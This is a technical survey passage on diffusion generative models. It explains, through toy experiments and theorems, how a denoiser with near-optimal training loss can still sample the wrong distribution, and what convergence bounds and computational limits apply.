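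Sahraee-Ardakan, Delbracio and Milanfar (2026) analyse the general case in *The Geometry of Noise*. They find that when the network isn't given σ, deterministic sampling magnifies a noise predictor's errors as the noise falls, but not a velocity predictor's. They tested both kinds of network without the noise level on points from two-dimensional circles placed in spaces of 2 to 128 dimensions. Both failed in 2 dimensions. In 8 and 32 dimensions, velocity prediction produced clean circles while noise prediction left scattered points, and in 128 both worked. Photographs vary in far more than two directions, so 128 dimensions might not be enough for them.

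If a network that isn't given the noise level σ predicts the score directly, its ideal output is the gradient of one log density, that of the data mixed over all noise levels. A denoiser without σ averages the scores at different noise levels after multiplying each by σ², so its output need not be a gradient.

### When the schedule gives the wrong noise level

In *Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality*, Kadkhodaie, Pooladian and colleagues (2026) removed σ from the sampler as well. Their sampler estimates the remaining noise at each step from the distance between y and the network's output, and stops when the estimate is small enough. They prove that it samples approximately correctly if the network is accurate and the data vary in few directions compared with the number of pixels. Sampling failed for data that filled both dimensions of a two-dimensional space.

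On 80 × 80 pixel images of faces and bedrooms, networks with and without the noise level σ as an input denoised equally well, but the samples from the network without σ looked better. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found a likely reason by training a separate network to measure the noise in partly generated images. In the ordinary sampler, these images contained less noise than the schedule specified, so the network received a σ that was too high and removed detail along with the noise. The sampler without a schedule did not have this mismatch. They compared image quality by eye, without FIDs.

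These results are mostly consistent with the score view for photographs, where a network that isn't given σ still approximates the score at each noise level by estimating the level from y. For data with few dimensions, its output can be a mixture that is not the score at any level. A network that is given σ can also produce the wrong score, because training only pairs each y with its true noise level, and a sampler can pair it with a different one.

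## Toy experiments in which trained denoisers generate the wrong distribution

Nobody knows the correct distribution of photographs, so it is hard to prove that an image model generates the wrong one. With toy data, the correct distribution has a formula. Toy data also make it easier to tell whether an error occurs because the network has not learned the ideal denoiser, the training set is too small, or the sampler's steps are too large.

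### Two clusters in the wrong proportions

Montanari drew data from two Gaussian clusters in n = 128 dimensions, one with 70 per cent of the samples and the other with 30. Each cluster has a variance of 1 in every direction. The centres differ by 1 in every coordinate, so they are √128 ≈ 11.3 apart and the clusters hardly overlap.

Four two-layer networks learned to denoise these data. One had 256 hidden units and trained on 5,000 samples for 500 passes. The other three had up to 512 hidden units and trained on 20,000 samples for up to 2,000 passes. Each network then generated 1,000 samples. In all four cases, the distribution of the generated samples along the line joining the two centres clearly differed from the correct one.

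The training data were good enough to learn the right proportions from, since the larger cluster's share in a random set of 5,000 samples is typically within 0.7 percentage points of 70 per cent. The results were the same with 200 and 400 sampling steps, so the step size didn't cause the error either. The networks are the remaining possible source, although a network with one hidden layer can in principle approximate the ideal denoiser closely.

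The ideal denoiser has a steep region that is hard to learn. Let h be the position of the noised sample y along the line, with h = 0 at the centre of the smaller cluster and h = 1 at the centre of the larger one. Within each cluster, h has a variance of (1 + σ²)/n. By Bayes' rule, the log odds that y came from the larger cluster are

log(0.7/0.3) + n(h − ½)/(1 + σ²)

The probability of the larger cluster therefore rises from 10 to 90 per cent over an interval of width 4.4(1 + σ²)/n. At σ = 1, this width is 0.07. The denoiser's output then moves 8.5 times as far along the line as its input in the middle of the interval, but half as far as its input far from the interval.

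The cluster proportions enter the formula only through log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. This term moves the point where both clusters are equally likely 0.85(1 + σ²)/n away from the midpoint.

| σ | Width of the steep interval | Shift due to the 70/30 proportions | Noised samples inside the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.008% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 10% |
| 6 | 1.27 | 0.24 | 50% |

At σ = 1, if a network treated the clusters as equally large, the error would show up on almost no training examples. Song and Ermon met the same problem when they used only the score of clean data. At σ = 6, the clusters' relative sizes affect the estimate for a large share of the samples. This is also roughly the noise level at which it is determined which cluster a sample will join. If the network's estimates are slightly wrong there, too many samples drift to one side, and later steps take them to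 the centre of the wrong cluster.

Montanari repaired the model by choosing the cluster before denoising. The program finds the direction in which the training data vary most, splits the data in two along it, and records the share on each side. A separate network learns to denoise each half. To generate a sample, the program picks a side at random, with probability equal to its recorded share, and runs that side's network. The samples matched the correct distribution much better. The ideal denoiser for a single Gaussian cluster is a linear function, so neither network has a steep region to learn.

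The repair requires two easily separated clusters, and photographs have no such obvious division. In a text-to-image model, the prompt provides part of this division but leaves many features of the picture unspecified. Montanari also expects a more complex network could have learned the original task.

In *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect this. They consider two Gaussian clusters in any number of dimensions and a network whose only error is in the clusters' proportions. If the centres are 9 standard deviations apart, the squared error in the proportion is at most about three times the amount by which the training loss exceeds its minimum. The proportions affect the loss through the intermediate noise levels, so a sufficiently well-trained network must get them right.

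But to guarantee an error below 5 percentage points, the excess loss, summed over all coordinates, must be less than about 0.001. In 128 dimensions, the unavoidable part of the loss is in the tens. A network can therefore have a training loss that looks nearly optimal and still generate the clusters in the wrong proportions.

### Wrong proportions from a perfect denoiser

A sampler that uses the exact denoiser can produce the same error if its steps are too large. *Optimizing Noise Schedules of Generative Models in High Dimensions* (Aranguri, Biroli and colleagues, 2025) analysed a deterministic sampler for two Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, with centres 2√d apart. The sampler starts from standard Gaussian noise and takes equal steps to clean data, along the straight-line mixture of noise and data used in flow matching.

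Suppose again that the clusters hold 70 and 30 per cent of the data. At the start, y contains no information about x, so the ideal estimate is the overall mean, which is 0.4√d from the midpoint toward the larger cluster. The first of ten equal steps moves every sample 0.04√d in that direction. For d = 10,000 this distance is 4, while the remaining noise along the line has a standard deviation of 0.9. Fewer than one sample in 100,000 is still on the smaller cluster's side, so practically all samples end in the larger cluster.

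Aranguri and colleagues prove that this happens whenever d grows and the number of equal steps stays fixed. If the starting noise is √d times as large, the proportions are correct, but the last steps are then too coarse and each cluster shrinks towards a point. Unequal steps solve both problems. With standard starting noise, half of the steps cover a short initial stretch, whose length is proportional to 1/√d, and half cover the rest. The number of steps then does not have to grow with d, whereas equal steps require about √d of them.

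Dennehy and colleagues found a similar effect with handwritten digits. They used ones and eights from MNIST, compressed by an autoencoder, and 40 per cent of the digits were ones. With an ordinary noise schedule and 100 steps, the relative error in the share of ones generated was within 1 per cent. When they altered the schedule to spend little time at the noise levels where the score depends on the proportions of ones and eights, the relative error rose to 31 per cent, or about 12 percentage points, but the digits looked just as good.

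This kind of error can occur even when the network is well trained, so it could also affect large models that use few steps to save time. Detecting it would require counting how often each kind of picture appears, since inspecting individual pictures would not reveal it.

### Samples in the gaps between clusters

The steep region can also cause errors at low noise, after the sampler should have settled on a cluster. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 50,000 numbers from three narrow Gaussian clusters, centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Some of the 100 million numbers it generated fell between the clusters, where the true distribution has almost no probability.

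At σ = 0.05, the probability that a noised number belongs to the cluster at 2 rather than the one at 1 rises from 10 to 90 per cent over an interval of 0.02. The ideal denoiser is therefore almost a step function, but the trained network learned a gentler slope. If a sample is near 1.5 late in the process, such a network also estimates a value near 1.5, so the sample may still be in the gap between the clusters when the noise reaches zero.

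When Aithal and colleagues ran the same sampler with the true score, no samples appeared in the gaps between clusters, so the error came from the network. Networks trained on more data generated fewer samples in the gaps. Using more denoising steps also reduced the number of these samples, and moving one cluster further away reduced the number in the gap next to it. In a two-dimensional grid of 25 clusters, the stray samples lay only between nearest neighbours.

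Pavlova and Wei also compared learned fields with known scores in two dimensions. One of their data sets had twelve elongated clusters arranged in a spiral. The learned fields tended to point straight to the cluster centres instead of following the more complicated paths of the true score. So even in two dimensions, a network may learn where the data are without learning the exact shape of the score.

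Samples in a gap can be detected while the sampler is still running. The denoiser is steep there, so its estimate of x keeps changing during the last steps, while for ordinary samples it settles. Aithal and colleagues filtered samples by the variance of these estimates. For the three clusters, the filter removed 95 per cent of the stray samples and kept 98 per cent of the others.

They suggest that the same mechanism explains why models generate hands with too many fingers. A network trained on 5,000 photographs of hands generated some hands with six to eight fingers. The filter removed 80 per cent of the faulty hands and kept 81 per cent of the correct ones. In a simpler test, each training image contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, but about 5 per cent of the generated images contained two of the same shape.

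The evidence for gaps between clusters is weaker here. Aithal and colleagues argue from a two-dimensional plot of the network's internal values that a picture with two squares is halfway between two training pictures in those values, although it is not halfway between them in its pixel values. A simpler explanation is the one Kamb and Ganguli give for extra limbs, that the network draws each region from its surroundings without tracking how many shapes the picture contains.

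### Pictures that should be all red or all blue

Montanari's second example tests a denoiser with two convolutional layers, in which each output pixel depends only on a 9 × 9 patch of the input. The data are artificial images of 512 × 512 pixels, half of them mostly red and half mostly blue, with smooth variations in colour. After training on 300 images, the denoiser generated pictures that had plausible colours in each small area but mixed red and blue areas overall.

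The distance between a red picture and a blue one explains why. Each pixel's red and blue values both differ by about 0.91 between the two, so the whole pictures are about 660 apart. As in the two-point example, the colour is determined when σ is around half that distance, so a denoiser that used the whole picture could determine it at about σ = 330. Two 9 × 9 patches are only about 12 apart, so at σ = 330 a patch contains almost no information about the colour. The local network can't determine the colour until σ is about 6, and then it does so separately in distant parts of the picture.

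The repair uses the linear measurements described under stochastic localisation. It adds the picture's average red, green and blue values, scaled up by a factor of 2, as extra inputs to the network at every position. The new pictures were much more uniform in colour. The repair also changes the network's last operation so that it computes the average colour of the network's own output, which the original network could not do. The improvement therefore comes partly from a better network and not only from a different observation.

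In both sets of published pictures, Montanari randomly swapped red and blue in whole images. This prevented the wrong proportions seen with the Gaussian clusters from obscuring the effect of the small patches.

### A theorem about short-range denoisers

A Gaussian version of the red-and-blue problem can be solved exactly. Arrange n coordinates in a circle and let

x_i = √α · g₀ + g_i

where g₀, g₁, …, g_n are independent standard Gaussian numbers. All coordinates share g₀, which plays the part of the overall colour. The denoiser is linear and estimates each coordinate from its own noised value and those of its r neighbours on either side.

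When all the coordinates move up or down together, the data have a variance of 1 + nα in that direction. The ideal denoiser would keep the fraction

(1 + nα)/(1 + nα + σ²)

of a common shift in y. Montanari's calculation gives the best that a short-range denoiser can do, which is to keep

(1 + (2r + 1)α)/(1 + (2r + 1)α + σ²)

This is what the ideal denoiser would do if there were only 2r + 1 coordinates. The sampler therefore generates common shifts that are far too small. The average of a sample's coordinates should have variance α + 1/n, but in the generated samples its variance is (1 + (2r + 1)α)/n. With α = 1, r = 4 and n = 10,000, the average should typically be about 1 away from zero, but in the generated samples it is typically only about 0.03 away.

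The theorem measures this error by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For fixed r and α, the total variation between the generated and correct distributions approaches its maximum of 1 as n grows.

The event that the average lies within 1/n^¼ of zero is enough to prove this. For n = 10,000 the threshold is 0.1, and 99.8 per cent of the generated samples fall within it, compared with only 8 per cent of correct ones. As n grows, these probabilities approach 1 and 0, because the generated averages shrink like 1/√n, faster than the threshold, while the correct ones do not shrink.

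The theorem assumes unlimited training data, the best possible denoiser of this kind, and infinitely small steps, so the whole error comes from the denoiser's short range. Montanari shows that correlations in the generated samples reach only about as far as the denoiser's window, even though one might expect many steps to pass information from neighbour to neighbour around the circle.

As with the images, adding the average to the observation solves the problem. The repaired denoiser estimates the shared part from the noised average, subtracts it, denoises each coordinate separately, and adds the shared part back. The generated distribution converges to the correct one, although this denoiser does not use the values of individual neighbours. In this example, an ordinary denoiser with a layer that averages over all its inputs could do equally well, since the ideal estimate of a coordinate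 depends only on its own noised value and the average of all the noised values.

The theorem does not apply to large image models with attention, but these models may not learn to use their long-range connections fully. Kamb and Ganguli show a picture generated by a network with attention. It is recognisably a dog but has three eyes, in places where their local formula also puts eye-like features.

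### Rules that no single part reveals

Several groups have used data with a hidden rule to train networks in which every output can depend on the whole input. *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used pictures of 8 or 16 brackets in which the numbers of left and right brackets were both even. A model that drew every bracket at random would obey this rule half the time.

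The network, a U-Net with attention, soon drew clear brackets. When trained on 5 per cent of the valid 16-bracket sequences, it broke the rule in half of its pictures until the end of training. When trained on half of the valid 8-bracket sequences, it eventually reproduced many training examples, but about a quarter of its pictures were still wrong.

The ideal denoiser shows why the rule is so hard to learn. Write each bracket as a single number, +1 or −1, so that the rule makes the product of all the numbers +1. Let m_j = tanh(y_j/σ²) be the estimate of number j from its own noised value, and let Π be the product of these estimates for all the numbers except number i. The ideal estimate of number i is

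(m_i + Π)/(1 + m_iΠ)

The other numbers matter only through Π. With 16 numbers at σ = 1, Π is typically about 0.01, so a network that doesn't use the rule has almost the lowest possible loss. At σ = 0.5, Π is typically about 0.6, but at that noise level each number's own noised value usually determines it almost completely. Not using the rule therefore barely raises the training loss, but it makes half of the samples wrong.

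Lu and colleagues also prove that if a two-layer network starts with very small weights and is trained on data of this kind, early training makes each output depend almost entirely on its own input. Once that dependence is complete, the network draws every number separately, and the gradient of the loss does not move the weights towards using the other inputs, because any two of the numbers in the data are independent.

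In another test, the pictures contained four handwritten digits, and the top two had the same sum as the bottom two. The training data included 470 of the 670 valid combinations. About 90 per cent of a transformer's pictures satisfied the rule, compared with 20.6 per cent of a U-Net's. But fewer than 0.5 per cent of the pictures showed one of the 200 combinations left out of training, whereas a model that had learned the rule would have generated those about 30 per cent of the time.

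The transformer had therefore mostly memorised combinations. Doing so lowers the training loss, because the training set contains only those 470 combinations. To see how the networks worked, Lu and colleagues measured how much of the output for one digit depended on that digit's own quarter of the picture. For the U-Net, this share stayed above 75 per cent. For the transformer, it started high and fell as the pictures began to satisfy the rule.

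A rule about sizes can be easier to learn approximately than exactly. In *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, Han, Han and colleagues (2025) trained U-Nets on simple drawings that satisfied both a coarse rule and an exact one. In one task, a pole's shadow had to fall on the opposite side from the sun and have exactly the right length. In another, one circle's radius had to be √2 times the other's.

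For each of four tasks, 25 to 42 per cent of the 2,000 generated pictures lacked a required element or were too unclear to measure. Only one of the rest broke a coarse rule, but they followed the exact rules only loosely. A statistic that is close to 1 for the training pictures was 0.85 for the shadows and 0.57 for the circles. The pattern was the same with more training data, larger pictures and transformers. Guiding the sampler with a classifier trained to recognise the exact rule raised the value for the circles to 0.67, but the classifier was right only 60 to 80 per cent of the time on such drawings.

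Han and colleagues attribute the failure to the training objective and support this with a theorem. However, the network in the theorem processes every patch separately, so it could not satisfy a rule linking two patches under any objective. The theorem makes the same point as the red-and-blue pictures and does not explain why a U-Net that processes the whole drawing gets the lengths slightly wrong. A small length error also adds little to the squared error, so training does little to correct it.

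Both groups also looked at Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, two large text-to-image models from 2024. Han and colleagues show pictures with impossible shadows and mirror reflections, but these are selected examples, so they don't show how often such errors occur. Lu and colleagues found that both models relied mainly on nearby regions when drawing text. That alone does not prove a fault, since the ideal denoiser for most pictures also relies largely on nearby regions.

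### How much data a long-range rule needs

The bracket rule is an extreme case because it leaves no trace in any smaller group of brackets. *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained* (Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues, 2025) studies rules that do leave such traces. In its artificial grammar, one symbol expands into a short string of symbols, each of which expands again, and so on. Each symbol can expand in m equally likely ways. Low-level rules link neighbouring symbols in the final sequence, and high-level rules link distant ones. Because the data are discrete, the forward process replaces symbols at random.

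The networks learned the low-level rules first. The number of training sequences they needed to satisfy the rules at level ℓ was roughly proportional to m^(ℓ+1). For m = 10, that is about 100 sequences for the first level, 1,000 for the second and 10,000 for the third, ignoring constants. Models trained on an intermediate amount of data produced sequences that were correct over short stretches but not as a whole.

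In this grammar, strings that come from the same hidden symbol tend to appear in similar surroundings. A network can use this to group the strings and then look for patterns among the groups. It can't do this with the brackets, because any 15 of the 16 look completely random.

The number of sequences needed to learn the whole grammar grows only as a power of the sequence length, so training on more data is a realistic way to learn rules of this kind. The network had an advantage, though, because its layers matched the structure of the grammar. Favero and colleagues also trained models on web text and ImageNet photographs, whose rules are unknown. Those models also generated samples that were coherent over longer distances as training time or the amount of data increased.

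## Whether a small training loss guarantees correct samples

Some networks in the toy experiments had a training loss close to the minimum but still generated the wrong distribution. Several theorems give conditions that rule this out. Chen, Chewi and colleagues proved in *Sampling is as easy as learning the score* (2022) that an accurate score is enough to sample accurately from almost any data distribution, including one with many separate clusters. Earlier theorems required the network to be accurate at every point, excluded data with well-separated clusters, gave no explicit error bound, or gave one that grew exponentially with the number of dimensions.

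### Conditions for correct samples

The theorem covers the random sampler. Its forward process runs for a time T and shrinks the data while adding noise, so that the noised data end up close to a standard Gaussian. Chen and colleagues make four assumptions:

- The average squared length of a clean sample is a finite number M².
- The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the data from a standard Gaussian is a finite number K.
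- At every noise level, the score changes at most L times as fast as its input.
- At every noise level that the sampler uses, the network's average squared distance from the true score is at most η².

With d coordinates and steps of length h, the total variation between the generated and correct distributions is then at most a constant times

√K · exp(−T) + (L√(dh) + LMh) · √T + η√T

The first term comes from starting the sampler with pure noise instead of fully noised data, and it shrinks quickly as T grows. The second comes from the step size. The third comes from the network and remains however small the steps are. T can be modest. The noise range used by Ho and colleagues corresponds to a T of about 5, so √T is only about 2.2.

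The assumption about L is restrictive even for simple data. In the two-point data set, the slope of the score at y = 0 is 9,900 at σ = 0.1 and grows without bound as σ falls. The number of steps in the theorem grows with L². If the data occupy only separate points or a thin surface, the total variation distance between the samples and the data is always 1, because the sampler's output is spread over the whole space. For such data, Chen and colleagues stop the sampler at a small noise level. They prove that its samples have nearly the distribution of slightly noised data, which is close to that of the original data.

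### Why the average error is enough

A network can't be accurate everywhere, because it has no training examples in regions where noised data almost never fall. A sampler might enter such a region after a few small errors. The proof avoids this difficulty by comparing whole trajectories.

Suppose that the sampler starts from the correct distribution and takes very small steps. In the process that only adds noise, one true reverse step from y is a Gaussian with mean y + Δ · score and variance Δ. The sampler's step has the same variance and mean y + Δ · Ŝ, where Ŝ is the network's estimate. The divergence between two such Gaussians is the squared distance between their means divided by 2Δ, which is

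(Δ/2) · ‖Ŝ − score‖²

Over a whole trajectory these divergences add up, each averaged over the places that the true reverse process visits:

KL(true trajectories ‖ sampler's trajectories) = ½ · (sum of Δ · E‖Ŝ − score‖² over all steps)

The average in this formula is over the true reverse process, which has the same distribution as noised data at each noise level, so it is the same average that score matching uses. The final samples' distribution is at least as close to the true one as the trajectories' distribution is, so a small average error guarantees nearly correct samples. If true trajectories rarely reach the regions where the network is inaccurate, the sampler's trajectories rarely reach them either. The continuous version of this argument is Girsanov's theorem. The argument requires fresh noise at each step, because the divergence between two different deterministic trajectories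 is infinite.

For a noise predictor, the sum becomes an integral over the logarithm of σ:

KL = ∫ (excess squared error in ε) d(log σ)

The excess is the loss above the unavoidable error, summed over all coordinates. Between Karras and colleagues' limits of σ = 80 and σ = 0.002, log σ changes by 10.6. If the excess is 0.001 at every noise level, the KL divergence is about 0.011. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by √(KL/2), so the probability of any event is wrong by at most 7.3 percentage points.

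This requirement is very strict for images. A total excess of 0.001 spread over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image is about 0.0000003 per value. With an excess of 0.0001 per value, the divergence could be 3.3, and the bound on total variation would exceed 1 and guarantee nothing. The samples might still be good, since the bound is only an upper limit on their error.

### How localisation bounds the step-size error

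Chen and colleagues' bound on the step-size error depends on L. *Nearly d-Linear Convergence Bounds for Diffusion Models via Stochastic Localization* removes this dependence. It assumes only that the data have a finite average squared length and that the network's total squared score error, weighted by step length, is at most η². (It also scales the data to unit variance, for convenience.) For a sampler that takes N steps and stops at a small noise level, the divergence is at most a constant times

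η² + κ²dN + κdT + d · exp(−2T)

κ controls the step size, and the steps get shorter as the noise falls. The number of steps needed is then roughly proportional to d, whereas in the best earlier result without an assumption about L it was proportional to d².

The localisation process shows where the improvement comes from. With t = 1/σ² and m for the posterior mean, the divergence between trajectories is

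½ ∫ E‖(sampler's estimate) − m(Y, t)‖² dt

Even with a perfect network, the sampler makes an error if it uses the estimate from the start of each step throughout that step. The error is the distance the posterior mean moves during the step. Because the posterior mean is a martingale, its expected squared movement equals the drop in the expected posterior variance. This variance starts at the total variance of the data and can't fall below zero, so the drops over all steps add up to at most the total variance, which is d if each of the d coordinates has variance 1.

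With equal steps of δ, the total divergence is at most ½ · δ · d. For the two-point run with twelve steps of 0.25, this bound is 0.125, even though the score of that data set becomes arbitrarily steep.

### What the training loss leaves out

These bounds depend on the network's error relative to the true score. The training loss isn't enough to calculate that error, because nobody knows how much of the loss is unavoidable for the population of photographs. A network that minimizes the loss on its training set has learned the empirical score instead. The theorems apply to that network too, with the training set in place of the population, but then they guarantee that the sampler reproduces training examples.

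Learning the true score can be much harder than sampling with it. Gupta, Parulekar and colleagues (2023) show that the number of training examples needed to learn an accurate score must grow as a power of the data's spread and of the desired accuracy, whereas the number of sampling steps grows only with their logarithms. Chen and colleagues point out that learning the score can also require too much computation. Learning some mixtures of Gaussians is believed to be computationally infeasible. If so, learning their scores must be infeasible too, because an accurate score would make it easy to sample from them.

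Huang, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *From Score Learning to Discretized Sampling*, bound the error of the whole process, from learning the score to generating samples, for a residual network. Their bound includes the errors from limited training data, imperfect optimisation, the starting noise and the step size. But they take the optimisation error as given, so the bound doesn't show that training will make it small.

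### Easy to sample, hard to denoise

Montanari and Vu show that even unlimited training data might not help. They give an example of a target distribution that is quick to sample, but whose ideal denoiser is believed to be infeasible to compute.

Each clean sample x is an n × n matrix built from a random vector u of length n. The vector has k nonzero entries at random positions, each equal to +1/√k or −1/√k with a random sign. The entry of x in row i and column j is u_i · u_j, so x has k² entries of ±1/k and zeros elsewhere, and its squared length is always 1. The matrix is sparse because most of its entries are zero, and it has low rank because a single vector determines it.

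The ideal denoiser has to weigh up every possible matrix. For n = 350 and k = 20 there are about 10³⁸ of them. In the observation process Y = t·x + W, two thresholds matter when n is large and k lies well between √n and n:

- Above t = 2k · log(n/k), the ideal denoiser recovers x almost exactly.
- Above t = n/2, a fast method also works. It finds the direction in which the noisy matrix is largest, its leading eigenvector, and uses this to estimate u. Below n/2, the noise hides that direction.

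For n = 350 and k = 20, these formulas give thresholds of about 115 and 175. Between them, Y contains enough information to identify x, but no known fast method recovers x.

The negative results depend on an unproved conjecture that, below t = n/2, no algorithm whose running time grows as a power of n can estimate x noticeably better than always answering zero. Montanari and Vu cite several lines of evidence for it from statistics and computer science, and compare its role to that of the assumption that P differs from NP, on which much of complexity theory depends. A neural network of practical size also runs within this time limit, so the conjecture applies to it however it was trained.

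The conjecture also determines what a good feasible denoiser must do below the threshold. Since x has squared length 1, always answering zero gives an error of 1. If a denoiser's output m̂ were correlated with x, multiplying it by a small constant c would give an error of

1 − 2c · E[m̂ · x] + c² · E‖m̂‖²

For small c this would be less than 1, which contradicts the conjecture. The output therefore has almost no correlation with x, and any length it has only adds to the error. So a near-optimal feasible denoiser outputs almost zero.

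### A near-optimal denoiser that generates zeros

Montanari and Vu start from any good feasible denoiser and change it in two ways. Well below the threshold, the new denoiser outputs zero whenever the original denoiser's output isn't small. Above the threshold, it first tests Y for a signal and outputs zero if none is detected. One such test checks whether the estimated matrix matches Y about as well as a real hidden matrix would.

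On properly noised data, these changes hardly ever have an effect. Below the threshold the original output was already close to zero, and above it the test nearly always detects x. If the original denoiser is reliable enough, the total squared difference between the two denoisers over all t falls faster than any power of 1/n, so comparing their losses could not distinguish them in practice.

The sampler, however, starts at Y = 0 without a hidden matrix. Below the threshold, the denoiser adds almost nothing, so Y is almost pure noise when it reaches t = n/2. The test then detects no signal, so the denoiser outputs zero and Y remains noise. In nearly every run the sampler ends at the zero matrix, although every correct sample has length 1.

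Montanari and Vu measure this error by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the generated samples would have to move to match the correct distribution. As n grows, this distance approaches 1 for any step size. That is about the largest value possible for a sampler that returns zero.

This example doesn't contradict the positive theorems, because it doesn't meet their condition. Between the two thresholds, the ideal denoiser returns nearly x while the feasible one returns nearly zero, so their squared distance is about 1. For n = 350, the formula for the divergence gives roughly ½ × (175 − 115) = 30, which is far too large for a useful guarantee. The feasible denoiser is close to the best that anyone can compute, but far from the true posterior mean. Someone who saw only the training loss would probably mistake the error in this range for unavoidable noise.

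### Every smooth near-optimal denoiser fails

This construction leaves open whether some other near-optimal denoiser could sample correctly. Montanari and Vu rule this out for denoisers that are smooth above the threshold, meaning that the output changes by at most a constant times the change in the noised sample y = Y/t.

This result uses a modified target, in which half of the clean samples are the zero matrix and the other half are sparse matrices with their average subtracted. Pure noise is then a normal training input, because it is a noised zero matrix, and a near-optimal denoiser must return almost zero for it once t is above n/2. When the sampler reaches that threshold, its input is still very close to pure noise. Because the denoiser is smooth, its output there is also close to zero, and so is every later output. The sampler therefore generates almost only zeros, although half of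 its samples should have a length of about 1, so the Wasserstein distance between the generated and target distributions is at least about ½.

Networks with a limited number of layers and limited weights are smooth in this sense. A feasible denoiser with abrupt jumps might still sample well, but its loss would be almost the same as the bad denoisers' loss, so minimizing the loss would be a poor way to find it.

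A further theorem explains why the difficulty is hard to avoid. Suppose a fast sampler could accurately reproduce the whole localisation process. We could then start it from any noised sample Y and run it many times. Each run would end at a clean sample drawn from the posterior given Y, so the average of these endpoints would approximate the posterior mean. This would give us a fast and accurate denoiser, which the conjecture rules out.

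### A poor denoiser that samples perfectly

The previous argument concerns samplers whose whole trajectories are correct. If only the final samples matter, a sampler can succeed with a terrible denoiser.

Montanari and Vu construct a denoiser that ignores Y, the sampler's current noisy state. It uses the sampler's first random draw to choose a matrix x′ from the target distribution, then returns x′ at every step. Y is then t · x′ plus noise that becomes negligible compared with t as t grows, so the sampler outputs x′, which has exactly the right distribution.

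It is useless as a denoiser, because x′ is unrelated to the x hidden in a noised sample. Both matrices have squared length 1 and they are nearly perpendicular, so the squared error is about 2 at every noise level, twice the error of always returning zero. A similar example for the two-point data set is a denoiser that tosses a coin before each run to choose +1 or −1, then returns that value at every step. Its mean squared error is 2, but exactly half of its samples are +1.

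A low score error is therefore sufficient for correct samples but not necessary. The rotations that Horvat and Pfister describe are a milder case, in which part of the score error leaves the distribution unchanged. The constant denoiser is artificial because it contains a separate method for sampling the target, and the diffusion adds nothing. Ordinary training would never produce it because its loss is so high.

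### A test with a trained network

To test the theory, Montanari and Vu trained a graph neural network, which processes the matrix the same way however its rows and columns are ordered. They used n = 350 and k = 20, and the zero matrix made up half of the data. For comparison, they ran the eigenvector method and a faster approximation to it.

The network had a lower error than both alternatives. None of the three got past the barrier at t = 175 (σ = 0.076), but all worked reasonably well above it. The matrices sampled with the network had lengths clustered near zero, which implies a Wasserstein distance of at least 0.48, close to the predicted 0.50. The experiment covers only one network at one matrix size, so it illustrates the conjecture but adds little evidence for it.

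The problem disappears if the diffusion model generates the vector u and the program then multiplies it out to get the matrix, because the ideal denoiser for u is easy to compute. But finding such a hidden description from data can be hard. Montanari and Vu expect the same failure for other targets, including sequences of bits that obey many random parity rules at once. Requiring a picture to have an even number of left brackets is a single parity rule, and its ideal denoiser has a simple formula. With many overlapping rules, denoising amounts to decoding a random error-correcting code, which is believed to be infeasible.

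Nobody has shown whether photographs have this kind of gap between the ideal denoiser and the best feasible one. Montanari and Vu advise caution about using diffusion sampling where other methods are available.

### What exact scores can compute

A related limit applies even when the network's score is exact. *Perfect diffusion is TC^0* (Liu, 2025) considers a diffusion model that reads a text and generates the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model works in a continuous space divided into one region per token, and it outputs the token whose region the sampler ends in.

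TC⁰ is a class of problems that can be solved with a fixed number of parallel layers. Each input length has its own circuit, and longer inputs may need more gates, up to some power of the length, but not more layers. Each gate computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold. An ordinary neural network with a fixed number of layers fits this description, and so does a Transformer.

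Liu assumes that one call of the network is a TC⁰ computation and that, for every text, the network gives the exact score of some distribution. Liu also assumes that samples from that distribution have an average length of at most 1 and that the correct token is more probable than any other by a fixed margin. Under these assumptions, the model can solve only problems in TC⁰, even with infinitely many denoising steps.

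The proof uses a convergence theorem like those above. With an exact score, the total variation after T steps is at most

c · d · (log T)³ / T

where c is a constant. The text's length doesn't appear in this formula, so some fixed number of steps gives the right token with nearly the same margin for texts of any length. A fixed number of calls to a network with a fixed number of layers is still a fixed number of layers. To remove the randomness, Liu repeats the calculation many times with random draws fixed in advance and takes the most common answer.

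Working out the combined effect of a long list of rearrangements of five objects is believed to be outside TC⁰. If it is, no exact-score model of this type could solve the problem in general, however many steps it took, because extra steps only make the sample more precise.

The theorem requires the dimension d to stay fixed as the text grows. d does stay fixed for a model that generates one token at a time, but for a model that denoises a whole passage at once, d grows with the length of the passage, and so does the number of steps in the proof. The theorem also doesn't limit what a model can work out by writing many intermediate tokens and reading each one before generating the next.

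If the network doesn't have to match any score, the limit no longer applies. Liu shows this with an imaginary pinball machine. The ball's position records the contents of several counters and the current line of a program, and the network's output is a force that guides the ball along grooves. Each groove carries out one instruction, such as adding 1 to a counter or jumping to another line if a counter is zero. Two such counters are enough to carry out any computation a Turing machine can. The sampler's noise could knock the ball out of its groove, but spacing the grooves far enough apart makes this as unlikely as desired.

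The pinball machine is a construction that nobody expects training to produce, but it shows that the limit comes from the exact score and not from the denoising loop itself. With an exact score, the sampler converges too quickly to carry out a long calculation. In Montanari and Vu's example, too, the difficult work has to happen inside the denoiser.

Trained networks fall between Liu's two cases. With an imperfect score, the bound gains a term, η times the square root of log T, that grows with the number of steps, so the proof fails. Liu conjectures that a similar limit holds when the score is good enough, but this remains unproved.

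### A training loss near zero and a wrong score

So far the training loss has been low but not zero. With a limited training set, a flexible model can push it almost to zero and still learn a badly wrong score. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, analyse this case for very wide networks whose weights barely change during training, so each network behaves like a weighted sum of fixed functions. In their analysis, the number of training examples grows in proportion to the dimension d, and each noise level has its own model.

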